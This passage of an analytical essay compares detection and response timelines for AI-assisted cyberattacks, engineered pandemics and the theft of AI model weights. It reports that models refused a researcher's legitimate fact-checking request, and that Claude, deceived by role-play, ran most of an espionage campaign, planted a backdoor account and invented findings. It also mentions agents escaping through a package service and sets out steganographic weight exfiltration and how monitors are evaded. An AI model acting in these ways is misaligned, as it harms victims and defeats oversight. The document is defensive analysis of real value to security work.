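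Mandiant measures dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects them. This is T_D measured from entry. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. It was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Koreans had gotten hired as remote IT workers.

A short dwell time can mean that the attackers revealed themselves after doing the damage. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. The attackers' share rose to 44% in ransomware cases, because they have to contact the victim to demand a ransom. If a ransomware group enters on Monday and leaves its note on Thursday, the victim's T_D is three days, which looks like fast detection, but the files are already encrypted.

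In other cases, companies can delete the evidence before anyone looks for it. Intruders using Brickstorm, a hidden program that gives them continued access to a network, stayed for an average of 393 days in the cases Mandiant examined. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim who finds an intruder after 393 days may have no record of the first 303 and be unable to establish what the intruder took. Deleting logs doesn't change T_O, because the trace did exist, but it makes the trace much less useful.

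Attackers spread through a network much faster. CrowdStrike (2026) defines breakout time as the period between initial access and movement onto another system. The average for criminal groups was 29 minutes in 2025, which CrowdStrike calls a 65% increase in speed, implying a 2024 average of about 48 minutes. The fastest case took 27 seconds. Some thieves don't need to move to a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that took over an employee's account and began stealing data from online services in under five minutes.

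Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into networks and then pass the access to another group, which does the real damage. Mandiant found that the median time to this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection, and the second group can use them whenever it likes, so the 22 seconds doesn't measure how long a victim has to react. Hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. An infection that looks minor may already be serious, so a company should not wait until morning to investigate the alert.

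Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability was −7 days in 2025, meaning that attackers began using exploited vulnerabilities an average of seven days before the patch came out. Even a company that installed every patch on the day of release would have been exposed during that time. A few flaws that spies used quietly for months could account for much of this mean.

Speed still matters for the other flaws. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the attacks CrowdStrike examined on flaws with published, working exploit code came within 48 hours of the code's publication. This figure covers only flaws that were attacked, and many never are. A company that tests each patch for two weeks before installing it is exposed when most of these attacks occur.

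It is less clear how much of this acceleration comes from AI. CrowdStrike reports an 89% rise in attacks by groups that use AI and presents AI as a cause of the faster breakouts. Mandiant did not see AI as the direct cause of breaches in 2025, and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human mistakes and basic weaknesses in organisations. The collapse of the hand-off time, for example, can be explained without AI, because criminals who used to sell access on a market now work together directly. But these data are from 2025, and AI models have become much better at hacking since then.

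### An espionage campaign run by Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case from 2025 of a human-directed attack in which AI did most of the work. It attributes the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

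The attackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Their software then split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, at times making several requests per second. People chose the targets and approved the important steps.

Anthropic gives times for two parts of the process. Claude took one to four hours to scan a target, find a flaw, write an exploit and use it, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude another two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. Together, the two parts took three to ten hours of machine work and at most half an hour of a person's time. Anthropic published no times for the steps in between, in which Claude collected passwords and moved through the network.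 If those steps took about as long, the attackers could have gone from the first scan to sorted data in a day or less.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. It has not said when the campaign began, so nobody outside the company can calculate T_D. Anthropic says only that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained, and that the role-play had worked for long enough to launch the campaign. Anthropic took at most ten days to cut off the accounts it identified, but that limit is much longer than the hours an attack needed.

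A ban also solved only part of the problem for victims. In one case, Claude had created a hidden user account through which the attackers could return, and Anthropic found evidence that they had passed access to other teams for long-term use. Victims had to find and close those routes themselves, and could do nothing about data the attackers had already taken.

Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results, which slowed them down. This accidental protection was never likely to last. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ten months later had no human operator to check their results.

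Anthropic could see the same customer attacking 30 organisations at once, which no single victim could see. It could do so only because the attackers used its service. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no model provider has a record of the activity, and the victim is again the first party able to notice the attack.

### The Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took cryptocurrency worth about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation. The thieves started preparing in June, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026), which summarises Binance's investigation.

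In June, an employee on Binance's wallet development team downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed afterwards, replaced the computer and changed the credentials. That would normally have been enough, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallets, and Binance could not undo that. In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fictitious company, met its supposed chief executive by video and downloaded malicious code. On October 20, the hackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines, then waited nine more days.

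The night of the theft is easy to reconstruct because blockchains are public. The times below come mainly from analysts quoted in 龙玥's *币安惊魂夜*, a Chinese account of the theft. The figure for the largest wallet comes from FintecDaily's *深度复盘币安 55 亿美元被盗案* (2026), a Chinese translation of an analysis by Blockaid, a company that monitors blockchains for suspicious transfers.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
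| About 20:05 to 20:09 | Five wallets lose 233 million units of the currency XRP |
| 20:16 | Money is leaving on a second blockchain, Base |
| 20:20 | Bitcoin is leaving; 18,270 coins, worth about $1.4 billion, go in a single block |
| 20:21 | Binance's main Ethereum wallet signs 50 authorisations that hand control to the attackers' program |
| 20:24 | The program empties that wallet of about $2.5 billion in one transaction |
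| 20:36 | Ten more wallets have sent funds to the same address |
| 23:56 | Last unauthorised transfer |

The attackers took most of the money in about 40 minutes. Binance's system raised an alert about large transfers and staff suspended withdrawals, but this did not block every way of moving money out. Staff also had to invent a procedure for revoking the authorisations during the theft, so mitigation took hours.

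Blockaid's system raised an alert less than two minutes after the Ethereum wallet emptied, and within 11 minutes its automated analysis had produced a diagnosis that the thieves had a copy of the wallet's private key. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published a few hours later, reported no evidence of a leaked key. Binance instead suspected that the attackers had used an engineer's laptop to submit withdrawals through Binance's own systems. Although the alert was correct, the diagnosis was probably wrong, which matters for the response because a new key would not help much if the attackers could get the signing system to use it.

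T_H depended on the asset stolen. Tether and Circle can freeze their dollar-pegged tokens at any address, so a theft of these tokens becomes permanent only when the thief exchanges them for something else. Freezing saved about $2.85 billion in total. No company can freeze bitcoin, so its T_H was the moment the transfer went through. About $3.45 billion remained out of reach. Binance promised to cover its customers' losses, which made the theft reversible for them but not for Binance. Customers had to wait four weeks, until November 26, for Binance to say that it had restored withdrawals, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026).

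The company had nine days to find the intruders if onset is the takeover of the developers' machines on October 20, or more than four months if onset is the June infection. The attackers also left public evidence before the theft. They drew money for fees on October 28 and later rehearsed the theft twice with test wallets on the open blockchain, though little about those rehearsals would have pointed to Binance. The company says it stopped 57 other suspected North Korean threats in 2026, so staff had no obvious reason to treat the June infection as more important than the others.

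The bitcoin transfers came fifteen minutes after the first XRP transfer, and the Ethereum wallet was empty after nineteen. A limit that automatically stopped all signing when one set of wallets drained unusually fast might still have prevented the theft of about $3.9 billion.

### The warnings of late 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September 2026. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models. The NCSC found nothing new in their methods, but the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks the NCSC had seen.

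This is encouraging, because good practice can prevent a break-in. A company that has fixed a flaw doesn't have to catch someone exploiting it before they do harm. But when attacks are cheap to launch, attackers make more attempts. If a company's defences stop 999 attempts in 1,000, it can expect one break-in a year at 1,000 attempts and ten at 10,000. Its defences are no worse, but its staff have to stop an intruder in time ten times as often. The NCSC's finding also covers only the attacks it knew about, and a careful espionage campaign that began in September could easily have remained hidden until the new year.

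On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (*FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, Newsweek, 2026). If the campaigns began in October, the public warning came about two months later, although the FBI may have told the targets earlier. A long T_D is most harmful at power and water companies, where an intrusion could progress from stealing files to breaking machinery.

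### Can automated defence keep up?

Defenders also have AI, and they need it because their systems raise more alarms than people could sort by hand. CrowdStrike's systems produce more than 14 million leads a day, from which its threat hunters send customers about 36,000 alerts a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

AI can also shorten the next step, working out what an alert means. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (Cadet, Koh et al., 2026) describes a system that searches network logs for known signs of attack and gives the results to a language model, which then answers questions such as which computer is infected. The system took one to two minutes per incident. With the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, it found an average of 94% of the correct answers across 17 malware scenarios. Newer models would probably do better. The search is the harder limit, because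 the researchers wrote its queries for the kinds of attack in the test, and a new kind of attack needs new queries. The system also relies on logs already collected, so it cannot help detect an intruder on a device that keeps no logs.

Recognising an attack faster helps much less if a person then has to approve every response. Suppose a defender wants to isolate the first computer before the intruder reaches a second, and the time to breakout is random with an average of 29 minutes. People take an average of 30 minutes to recognise the attack and then exactly 30 to act, while software takes two minutes for each. The table shows the defender's chance of success, calculated with the formula from *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance*, and the last column shows that chance if AI helps attackers to move twice as fast.

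| Recognition | Response | Average breakout 29 minutes | Average breakout 14.5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 17% | 4% |
| Software | People | 33% | 11% |
| People | Software | 46% | 28% |
| Software | Software | 87% | 77% |

Only the fully automatic defence copes well with the faster attacker. The inputs for human defenders are guesses, and reaching a second computer is not yet irreversible harm, so a defender who fails to stop the attacker by then can still prevent that harm. But the Binance theft followed the same pattern, with the outside alert taking two minutes and the response taking hours.

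False alarms also trigger automatic responses. If software wrongly isolated a computer for one in a million of CrowdStrike's daily leads, it would interrupt 14 machines a day across all customers. The interruption is minor for an office laptop, since someone can reconnect it within the hour, but may not be for a hospital's main server or a power station's controls. It therefore makes sense to automate the responses that are easy to undo, and to have people decide quickly about the rest.

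Software can also repair some damage. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) had AI agents check after each step whether they had caused an incident and clean up if so, with success rates above 90%. But their experiments tested agents' own errors, not intruders who resist removal. A check after each step also comes too late when the step is irreversible, like sending a file to a stranger.

Haste does the most to create new problems when organisations patch software. AI now finds flaws in large numbers, and organisations are rushing to fix them before attackers can use them. In mid-November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency within a week. The government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages, and Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. But the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech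 outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to hurried patching of flaws that AI had found.

A patch that takes a system down for a day is usually a better outcome than a stolen database, because the outage ends. The comparison is harder when people's lives depend on the system. Installing a patch on a few machines first and watching them for some hours catches many bad patches, but it adds those hours to M for all the other machines. Most attacks that use published exploit code arrive within two days, so a company has time for a trial of a few hours, but probably not for the two weeks that used to be comfortable.

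## Epidemics started with AI help

Once a contagious pathogen has infected people, it can spread without further help, so arresting whoever released it does not stop the epidemic. A network intruder, by contrast, usually has to keep working to do more damage, so locking the intruder out ends the attack. Defenders against a pathogen therefore have one window before release, when they can still prevent the epidemic by stopping the attacker, and another after release, when they have to contain the outbreak itself.

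Before someone releases a pathogen, the evidence consists of their preparations, such as questions to an AI model, purchases of equipment and orders for synthetic DNA. AI companies, suppliers and the police can act on this evidence, and if they prevent the release, nobody falls ill. After the release, infections are the only evidence left, and health authorities can limit the damage but rarely prevent all of it.

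Onset and T_H need separate definitions for each window. For the preparations, onset is the start of the work and T_H is the moment of release. For the epidemic, onset is the first infection, and T_H has no single value. Every death is irreversible, and the first may come before anyone knows that there is an epidemic, but the final number of deaths isn't determined for months. A response that is too late for the first thousand victims may still save millions, so the useful measure after release is how many people have caught the disease by the time countermeasures work.

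The release could also be accidental. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI may make laboratory accidents more common, because more people will attempt ambitious experiments, some of them in poorly equipped laboratories. Monitoring for malicious intent would miss these people. But if a laboratory promptly reports its accident, health authorities can respond much earlier than they could after an attack.

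### What AI companies and DNA suppliers can see

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added special biological safeguards to their strongest models. Automated monitors read users' questions and the model's answers and block those that appear dangerous, and the companies can ban the accounts involved. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases of biological misuse. *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026) reports that one user was researching how H5N1 bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic banned the accounts.

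*People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, a commentary from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, presents the disclosure as encouraging because Anthropic disrupted all five cases and shared intelligence with the authorities where appropriate. But the disclosure covers only detected cases, so it cannot show how many the monitors missed. As with cyberattacks, people can also avoid the monitors by running an open-weight model.

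Even a complete record of conversations would leave the user's purpose uncertain. Vaccine developers and attackers can ask the same questions, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that "it is often difficult to distinguish between them". Strict filters also hinder biosecurity researchers, as they hindered Hugging Face's investigators. Turner (2026) announced a review of biosecurity research in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* and described in a footnote trying to have AI agents fact-check the review. Nearly every model refused, so Turner checked it by hand.

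An order for DNA is more specific evidence than a conversation, because it shows somebody moving from reading to laboratory work. Panjabi proposes treating an order for a dangerous AI-generated sequence as one of three triggers for action. The others are evidence that somebody without advanced training used AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert, and proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires. Those two would show that the general danger has grown, while a suspicious order could expose a particular plot in time to stop it.

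This works only if the supplier checks its orders. Kaufman, who co-leads the pathogen-detection team at the non-profit SecureBio, told a defence conference that many DNA synthesis companies screen inadequately. According to Panjabi, a bipartisan US Senate bill on screening had not advanced between January and October 2026. If nobody screens an order, it still leaves a first trace (T_O), but only investigators who look back after the outbreak will find it.

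### How much AI adds to an attacker's ability

People who expect AI to help attackers a great deal point to test scores. For one test, 57 expert virologists wrote 322 difficult questions about laboratory virology. Grimm reports in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* that the leading models of 2025 beat the vast majority of experts on it. By 2026, the best models outscored every expert SecureBio had tested, even in the expert's own field.

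Sceptics reply that answering questions is different from doing experiments. Panjabi argues that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory, and that AI has not yet removed those barriers. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran in mid-2025. Active Site gave 153 beginners a series of laboratory tasks, and let some use AI models while the rest had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

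The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists within weeks. It is much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026, or about people who already have some training. To settle the dispute, researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models, preferably with participants of varying skill, rather than ask more multiple-choice questions.

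The kind of help AI gives an attacker affects how much time defenders have before a release. If AI mainly supplies knowledge, the attacker still has to spend months on physical work that leaves traces. If it also replaces practical experience or directs an automated laboratory, the preparations take less time and involve fewer people who might notice and report them.

### The arithmetic of delay

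Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially. If they double every d days, then I₀ infections become

I₀ × 2^(t/d)

after t days. At a three-day doubling time, ten days of delay multiply infections by 2^(10/3), or about ten.

| Doubling time | Growth in ten days | Time from 100 to 8 million infections |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 10-fold | 49 days |
| 5 days | 4-fold | 81 days |
| 7 days | 2.7-fold | 114 days |

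In the fastest case, an epidemic takes seven weeks to reach eight million people, about 0.1% of the world's population, and ten more days to reach 1%. The formula stops working once many people are immune or have started to avoid each other, but by then the early chances to contain the disease are gone.

COVID-19 gives a real example of how long recognition takes.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-October to early December 2019 | Likely period of the first human infection, judging from the virus's genetic diversity |
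| First half of December | The first known patients fall ill in Wuhan |
| December 27 to 30 | Doctors report unusual cases of pneumonia, and the city's health authority alerts hospitals |
| December 31 | The World Health Organization (WHO) learns of the cluster |
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome |
| January 20 | China publicly confirms that the virus spreads between people |
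| January 23 | Wuhan goes into lockdown |
| January 30 | WHO declares an international emergency |

If the first infection happened in mid-November, doctors noticed the cluster about six weeks later. The authorities took another three weeks to confirm publicly that the disease was contagious, the fact that mattered most for the response. The lockdown came 23 days after the report to WHO. In that time, an epidemic that doubles every five days grows 24-fold, and one that doubles every three days grows about 200-fold. As with OpenAI's misjudged alert in June 2026, a better sensor would not have shortened this part of the delay.

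The doctors were early, though, when measured by the share of people infected. Epidemiologists at Imperial College London estimated in January 2020 that about 4,000 people in Wuhan had fallen ill by January 18, or 0.04% of the city's 11 million. The share was much smaller when the first doctors raised the alarm in December. They could spot the outbreak that early because the virus quickly made some patients seriously ill with similar symptoms, and several of these patients went to the same hospitals.

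### When infected people feel well

Kaufman worries most about a "stealth" pandemic, in which a disease spreads widely before it causes recognisable symptoms. HIV is a slow example, since people can pass it on for years while feeling healthy. By the time doctors see a cluster of unusual cases, much of the population may already be infected. A disease can also spread unnoticed if its early symptoms look like a common cold, because doctors rarely investigate colds.

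If infections double every d days and symptoms appear s days after infection, about 2^(s/d) people have been infected for each person who has fallen ill, because everyone who is ill today caught the disease at least s days ago. With a doubling time of three days and symptoms after five, that ratio is about three. With symptoms after 30 days, it is about 1,000, so about 100,000 people have been infected when the hundredth patient falls ill. Faster reporting by doctors cannot shorten the 30-day delay, because patients have no symptoms to report before then.

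### Looking for the pathogen instead of the patient

Infected people often shed genetic material from a pathogen before they feel ill, and much of it ends up in the sewers. *U.S. Genomic Surveillance* (Adalja, Cicero and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to find it. Targeted tests, which copy a chosen piece of genetic code until a machine can detect it, are the fastest and most sensitive, but they can find only pathogens chosen in advance. Panels of probes can detect many known pathogens at once. Untargeted sequencing, also called metagenomics, reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle find an entirely new pathogen, but it costs more and typically takes at least several days.

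Targeted tests have a strong record against known diseases. *A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) describes how Israel's routine monitoring found polio in sewage from the town of Rahat in 2013. The authorities began a mass vaccination and eliminated the virus before any child was paralysed. Israel already had a test and a vaccine for polio, but neither would be available for a new pathogen.

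Untargeted sequencing has also had some successes. Lungfish (2026), a research group, found measles in wastewater from two US states before anyone had reported a case there. SecureBio (2026) reports that its partner network detected measles from a single patient in an area of more than a million people, but the network does not know how many other cases it missed.

Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues at the Nucleic Acid Observatory (now SecureBio's detection team) studied how reliable such a system could be. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, they combined 481 untargeted samples from four earlier studies with estimates of how many local people had each of 11 viruses. They then used a statistical model to estimate what fraction of the genetic fragments in a sample would come from a virus if 1% of people caught it in a week. For the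 COVID-19 virus, Kaufman gives a typical figure of about one in ten million. The study counts 100 such fragments as a detection, which at that rate requires reading about a billion fragments. If a hundredth as many people are infected, it requires reading about 100 billion, which is why early warning is expensive.

The table combines this study's costs with other estimates from the same group.

| System | Pathogen | Cost per year | Share infected at the alarm |
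|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted wastewater, one site (Grimm and colleagues) | Sheds like COVID-19 | $144,000 to $11.8 million | 1% |
| Untargeted wastewater, one site (Grimm and colleagues) | Sheds like COVID-19 | $2 million to over $1 billion | 0.01% |
| Wastewater with probes for known viruses, one site (Grimm and colleagues) | COVID-19 | $69,100 to $287,000 | 0.01% |
| Wastewater and nasal swabs (Kaufman) | Novel | About $10 million | 0.1% |
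| Nasal swabs at 20 US airports (Grimm) | New respiratory pathogen | $44 million | 0.015% of air travellers |
| Aircraft wastewater at six airports (Grimm) | Partly different range from swabs | $10 million | 0.04% of travellers |

The ranges in the first three rows come from differences between the earlier studies. Sewer systems and laboratory methods vary so much that the same number of infected people left hundreds of times more viral material in one study's samples than in another's. How early an alarm comes also depends on the virus. *Scaling the NAO’s Stealth Pathogen Early-Warning System* estimates that a virus that sheds like influenza A would typically infect about 2% of people before an alarm, even with three of the largest sequencing runs every week. Nasal swabs contain much more viral material per sample, but someone has to collect them, and Kaufman's team collects about 30 an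 hour in busy public places.

All these percentages refer to the people a system monitors. CASPER, the network SecureBio works with, had 27 sites in nine US states by the end of 2025 and covered 13 million people (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026, *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States*). That is about 4% of the US population. If an outbreak begins elsewhere, far more people will have caught the disease by the time it reaches 0.1% of a monitored city.

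A $10 million system would therefore probably not have beaten Wuhan's doctors, who noticed COVID-19 well before 0.1% of the city had it. *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima et al., 2026) reports a more favourable result from a model of a deployed military force, in which environmental sampling detected the original COVID-19 virus faster than wearable sensors or reports of symptoms. The difference may be because a military base is much smaller than Wuhan, so each infected person makes up a larger share of the sample. The advantage shrank when the disease spread very easily, when few infected people were asymptomatic, or when people became infectious soon after infection. So sequencing is most valuable against a stealth pathogen, which doctors would notice very late.

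### From a sample to a decision

A sequencing alarm reflects how far a disease had spread on the day staff collected the sample. SecureBio's usual time from sample to result was 14 days in 2026, and its partners' fastest was seven. Suppose 0.1% of a city has caught a disease when staff collect the sample, and the number of people who have caught it doubles every three days. By the time the result arrives 14 days later, 2.5% of the city will have caught it. If the result took three days, 0.2% would have caught it.

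The OpenAI Foundation has given SecureBio $17.2 million, largely to cut the turnaround to three days. Saving 11 days would help as much against this disease as making the system 13 times as sensitive, which would take about 13 times as much sequencing. Against a disease whose cases double every seven days, it would match only a threefold gain in sensitivity. Speed is therefore the better investment against fast epidemics, but its advantage over deeper sequencing shrinks when epidemics grow more slowly.

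Someone then has to decide whether the alarm is real. Kaufman's system looks for genetic sequences that appear engineered, and by the time of the talk it had found three. All came from a common laboratory tool derived from HIV, probably through contamination, so the system had correctly detected engineered sequences, but none was a threat. SecureBio now has AI models sort the clear-cut alerts, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 80%.

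Health officials need rules for handling the remaining alerts. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) argues that governments must prepare these rules, and the staff to apply them, while they build the technology. Panjabi gives an example from 2023, when H5N1 infected a father and daughter in a Cambodian village and the daughter died. The White House had already agreed that sustained spread between people would trigger a major response. Officials compared emergency-room data from the area with earlier years, found no unusual rise, and did not alert the president. Without an agreed trigger, they might have spent days debating what the two cases meant.

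In the United States, the information often does not reach the people who need it. Adalja and colleagues found that some airport programmes do not routinely pass results to the nearest city. Federal spending on genomic surveillance fell from about $360 million a year to $155 million in 2026, and the president's budget request for 2027 is $70 million. The larger budget paid for some monitoring of 45% of the population, mostly with targeted tests that would miss a new pathogen.

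### Vaccines, masks and clean air

In 2020, Britain authorised the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have vaccines ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Meeting that target would have saved a great many lives in 2020. But if infections double every three days, they double 33 times in 100 days, enough in theory for a single infection to grow past the population of the world. Producing and distributing the doses takes longer still. A vaccine therefore arrives in time against a fast epidemic only if something else has slowed the spread.

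How much slowing is enough depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. In a simple model in which everyone mixes evenly, the share z of people who eventually catch the disease satisfies

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

In the next table, the epidemic starts with an R of 2.5 and a doubling time of three days, and measures prevent part of the transmission until the epidemic ends.

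| Transmission prevented | R | Doubling time | Share eventually infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3 days | 89% |
| 30% | 1.75 | 6 days | 71% |
| 51% | 1.2 | 20 days | 34% |
| More than 60% | Below 1 | Infections fall | Few, if measures start early |

If masks prevented 30% of transmission and cleaner indoor air prevented 30% of the rest, together they would prevent 51%. An epidemic with 100,000 infections when the alarm was raised would then grow to about 3 million in 100 days instead of reaching most of the world, so vaccines could still protect nearly everyone.

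These 30% figures are assumptions, and ordinary mask campaigns achieve less. In a large trial in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic, a campaign raised mask-wearing from 13% to 42% and reduced symptomatic infections by about 9%. Well-fitting respirators filter far better than the cloth and surgical masks in that trial, but a country can hand them out within days only if it has stockpiled them.

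Filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light take longer to install than masks do to put on, so they also have to be in place before an outbreak. But equipment that runs all the time slows an airborne disease from the first infection, before anyone has detected it. This is especially useful against a stealth pathogen, which may go undetected for so long that no vaccine programme could make up for the delay.

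## Theft and copying of AI models

Stolen model weights, like a released pathogen, can't be recovered by catching the person responsible. The theft is also easy to miss, because the thief takes a copy and the owner's model keeps working. Revoking the thief's password prevents further copying but does not retrieve the files already taken, so T_H is the moment the copy is complete, even if the thief spends months training the model to drop its safeguards before attacking with it.

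Stolen access is much easier to recover from. Criminals steal a company's credentials for an AI service and resell the use of it, which investigators call LLMjacking. This has cost some victims more than $100,000 in a day, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). But the criminals lose access to the model as soon as the victim revokes the credentials.

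An owner who discovers a theft of model weights halfway through can still prevent most of the harm, because part of a model is usually worth far less than the whole. Owners of other secrets lack this advantage. For example, every record stolen from a medical database does some damage, even if the thief never gets the rest.

### How long a copy takes

The time depends on the size of the model and how fast data can leave. One terabyte, a plausible size for a leading model, is 8 trillion bits. The last column assumes the thief first compresses the weights to a sixteenth of their size.

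| Outgoing speed | One terabyte | Compressed 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 58 days |

At a gigabit per second, only a very alert defender can interrupt the copy. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recently staged attacks on two organisations at once. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organisation took infected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes, while those at the other never responded. A response after 20 minutes would prevent most of an uncompressed terabyte from being copied, but would come too late if the terabyte had been compressed. At 10 megabits per second, the full copy takes nine days, still less than the median 14 days that intruders went undetected in Mandiant's 2025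 cases.

A developer can limit this speed by capping how much data may leave the computers that hold the weights. If the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief can take at most 10 gigabytes of weights a day, even with full control of the servers. The cap delays T_H rather than speeding up detection, so slow detection may still be fast enough.

The cap on outgoing data has to apply to the total from all servers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a thief who controls 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server may send 100 kilobits per second, together they can send a gigabit per second, which cuts the time to steal the weights from 2.5 years to 2.2 hours. The cap also has to cover every route out. OpenAI's escaped agents, for example, reached the internet through a service meant to supply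 software packages.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A popular AI service can't set a very low cap on outgoing data, because it has to send answers to its customers. If it sends a terabyte of text a day, a thief who took over the whole channel could copy a one-terabyte model in a day. Customers would notice at once if their answers turned into gibberish, so a careful thief hides the weights in normal-looking answers, for example by using the next bit of the weights to choose between two equally suitable words.

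Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate how long this would take with a formula:

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a constant chance p of noticing each day, a theft that takes T days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

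In their example, a thief uses 200,000 accounts to copy a 3.6-terabyte model through answers in which a tenth of the bits carry hidden data. They assume the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day. This seems low, so the table adds a column for 5%, which gives a median detection time of about two weeks.

| What the service sends | Compression | Time to copy | Thief succeeds (0.1% a day) | Thief succeeds (5% a day) |
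|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 6,000 days | 0.2% | Almost never |
| Text | 32-fold | 188 days | 83% | Less than 0.01% |
| Text and images | None | 118 days | 89% | 0.2% |
| Text and images | 32-fold | 3.7 days | 99.6% | 83% |

The outcome depends heavily on whether the service sends text or images, because one image contains as much data as hundreds of pages of text. A developer gains much more time by letting the servers that hold the weights send only text and generating images elsewhere.

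It is less certain that a thief could compress a leading model 32-fold. Ordinary compression has to produce a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it with more training. Brown and colleagues shrank a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After repair, it scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, down from 56.5%. The score of a model with 7 billion parameters fell much further, from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.52 bits, though it got only a twentieth as much repair training. Measurements of the weights suggest that larger models may compress better, but the researchers did not repair and test one. A thief with a large computing budget could probably manage 16-fold compression, and a prudent defender would plan for it.

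Developers can also check answers for hidden data. In the system that Rinberg and colleagues propose, a trusted computer repeats the calculation behind an answer and compares the wording. Tiny rounding differences between machines can change the wording even when nobody has interfered, so a thief can hide some data in the mismatches. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, a theft of a terabyte that would have taken one day would take more than 200 days, or about 13 days if the thief compressed the data 16-fold.

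*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) improved on this by adding up weak evidence across many answers. Its monitor caught a thief who did not know the random numbers used to pick each word after a median of 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms in the tests. A thief who did know them could hide 0.03 bits per token (a word or part of a word) in one model's answers without setting off an alarm within 250 answers. If a token averages four characters, a service that sends a terabyte of text a day sends 250 billion tokens. At 0.03 bits per token, a terabyte of weights would take nearly three years to leak, or about two months if compressed 16-fold. A real theft would involve far more than 250 answers, so the monitor might well catch it before all the weights had leaked.

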